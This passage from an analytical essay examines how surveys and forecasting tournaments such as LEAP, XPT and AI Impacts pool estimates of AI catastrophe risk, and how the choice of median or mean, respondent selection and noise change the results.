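| Respondent | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Case 1: chance of rapid | Case 1: overall risk | Case 2: chance of rapid | Case 2: overall risk |
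|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 80% | 8.4% |
| B | 40% | 5% | 80% | 33% | 50% | 22.5% |
| C | 1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.55% | 10% | 0.19% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 50% | 2.8% | 50% | 8.4% |

Combining the medians gives 50% × 10% + 50% × 2%, or 6%, in both cases. The actual median of the overall risks is 2.8% in one case and 8.4% in the other. Combining means would also give the wrong result if the people who expect rapid progress also consider it more dangerous, as in case 1. An analyst has to calculate each person's overall risk before pooling.

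LEAP's published forecasts don't allow this calculation. The ninth wave's summary gives no risk for the panel's third scenario, moderate progress, and the panel didn't estimate how likely each scenario was. Instead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone could be nearly certain of that split and still think there is almost no chance that progress will actually be rapid.

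For another result, the institute did use the correct order, dividing each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause and then taking the median of the ratios. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

### Broader definitions of catastrophe

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by the same date were 1% and 5%. A journalist could report any of these figures as the chance of "major harm from AI".

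The MIT Delphi panel's definition of catastrophe is closer to the smaller disaster. A risk counts as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel considered 24 risks, including inequality and environmental harm. Its mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of these risks, assuming organizations and governments carry on as they are. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

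Saeri and colleagues caution that these means summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. The answer format could also have raised the means. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, so an expert who had no idea and divided it evenly would give 20% to "catastrophic". If a fifth of the panel did this and everyone else gave "catastrophic" 1%, the mean would be 4.8%.

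The same panelists rated all 24 risks, many of which overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding the 24 probabilities would therefore count some disasters more than once.

### Who was invited and who replied

Before a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a slightly reworded version of the question put to the AI researchers and had people choose a range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60%. The changes to the question and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the difference from the researchers' answers. But people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, which likely explains much of the difference.

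Selection also affected the XPT. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major threat. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on an unusual tournament might also be more willing to take unusual risks seriously.

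Groups of skilled forecasters also disagree. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people at 2.13%. A takeover need not kill that many, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable, but the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap.

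AI Impacts did more than most surveys to avoid selecting worried people. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the researchers it contacted replied, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. The median estimate was 5% both for the whole group and for respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI.

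That check concerns the median, and the mean could still be too high. Suppose researchers who would answer at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the rest. They make up 47% of respondents, but would then be 31% of all researchers. If the others average 2.5%, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 11%. This correction is substantial, but switching to the median lowers the estimate more.

When opinion is divided into two camps, the median can be the pooled estimate most sensitive to who takes part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration with 22 people, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. If 11 people held each view exactly, the mean would be 10% and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.7%, but any number between the two views would qualify as the median.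 Adding one concerned person would make the median 20% and adding one skeptic would make it 0.12%, while either addition would move the mean by less than half a percentage point.

The next table compares these influences, using medians except where it mentions another pool.

| What changes | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool: median or mean, AI Impacts' general question | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
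| Pool: median or mean, XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | At least 0.3% | At least 3,000 |
| People: XPT superforecasters or AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| People: AI researchers or the Harvard audience | 5% | About 50% | 10 |
| Wording: AI Impacts' general or control question | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Event: extinction or catastrophe by 2100, XPT experts | 3% | 12% | 4 |
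| Scenario: slow or rapid progress, LEAP, by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

For the long horizons, the choice of respondents matters at least as much as the choice between the mean and the median. For 2030, where the typical superforecaster's answer is tiny, the choice of respondents matters far more than anything else in the table. These comparisons are imperfect because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and the XPT's groups differ in both selection and expertise.

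Forecasting websites have the same problems. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports in a later revision that Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. On an older set of Metaculus questions about a population decline of more than 95%, one pool implied a 12.2% chance by 2100 and another 3.7%.

### Noise or information

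About 66 of the AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a probability of 70% or more. The median limits the influence of these answers, as it should if they are mostly error, but it also discards the information in them if these researchers have noticed something that others have missed. The median would still be 5% if every respondent who answered at least 10% (47% of the total) had instead answered 100%.

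We can't tell from the distribution of the answers which reading is right. Suppose all the researchers would settle on 5% if they thought carefully, but their answers contain normally distributed errors in log odds with a standard deviation of 2.4. The mean would be about 16% and the 95th percentile 73%, close to the actual 16.2% and 70%. Genuine disagreement with the same spread would produce the same numbers.

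Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help show how much of the variance in their answers is temporary error. If their two sets of log odds had a correlation of 0.8, about a fifth of the variance would be temporary error, and removing it would lower the mean in this example from 16% to about 14%. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean would fall to about 11%. LEAP could repeat its questions about catastrophe, since it already returns to the same panel. But repetition wouldn't reveal a lasting error, such as a habit of giving high numbers to every frightening event.

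In the XPT, people who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear disasters. This could reflect a shared view about how fragile civilization is, or a general tendency to choose high or low numbers. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by using the tournament's public data to examine answers about natural extinction risks, such as asteroids, for which there is better evidence. Someone whose asteroid estimate is far above the others probably tends to give high numbers, and an analyst could allow for that when interpreting the person's answer about AI.

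People who disagree only because they have different information should move closer together once they share it, but over four months in the XPT, neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views. Random errors can't explain the lasting gap either, because they would tend to cancel out within each group. A better explanation is that the groups started from different base rates or weighed the same arguments differently. If so, no method of pooling their forecasts can recover a single full-information probability.

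Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favor a psychological explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. This is a reason to be cautious about the highest answers and, less clearly, the lowest ones, although skeptics didn't change their minds either.

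Other evidence favors the information reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. If those ideas are sound, people who know them have relevant evidence that a median can leave out. However, AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities that were similar to other researchers' or only somewhat higher. A better test would give a random half of respondents the main arguments on both sides and compare the two halves' answers.

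Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, so the choice between them makes almost no difference here. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models may largely be repeating published estimates, so despite their agreement, the 241 answers could contain little more evidence than one.

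A common source may also have influenced the XPT's participants. Their background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. An answer near 5% could therefore reflect either a considered view or the influence of the list.

### When respondents don't think the probability is small

Many respondents asked about this century give probabilities well above 5%. The 59 summit attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a quarter at or below 14% and a quarter at or above 50%. Their mean of 34.1% is only 1.4 times their median of 25%. Judging from the quartiles, the geometric mean of odds is roughly 27%. Dropping one answer of 95% would lower the mean by only about one percentage point.

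Most of the severe distortions described earlier therefore don't arise in this survey. Extremizing away from 50% still matters, but far less than near zero. A factor of √3 would roughly halve the median, from 25% to 13%, but would lower a forecast of 0.38% about 60-fold.

These answers may not represent other people's well, which is the larger uncertainty. The organizers invited people for their work on threats to humanity, and the published figures include only those who agreed to share their answers. The question also covered all causes, so the answers aren't strictly estimates of AI risk.

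Respondents disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
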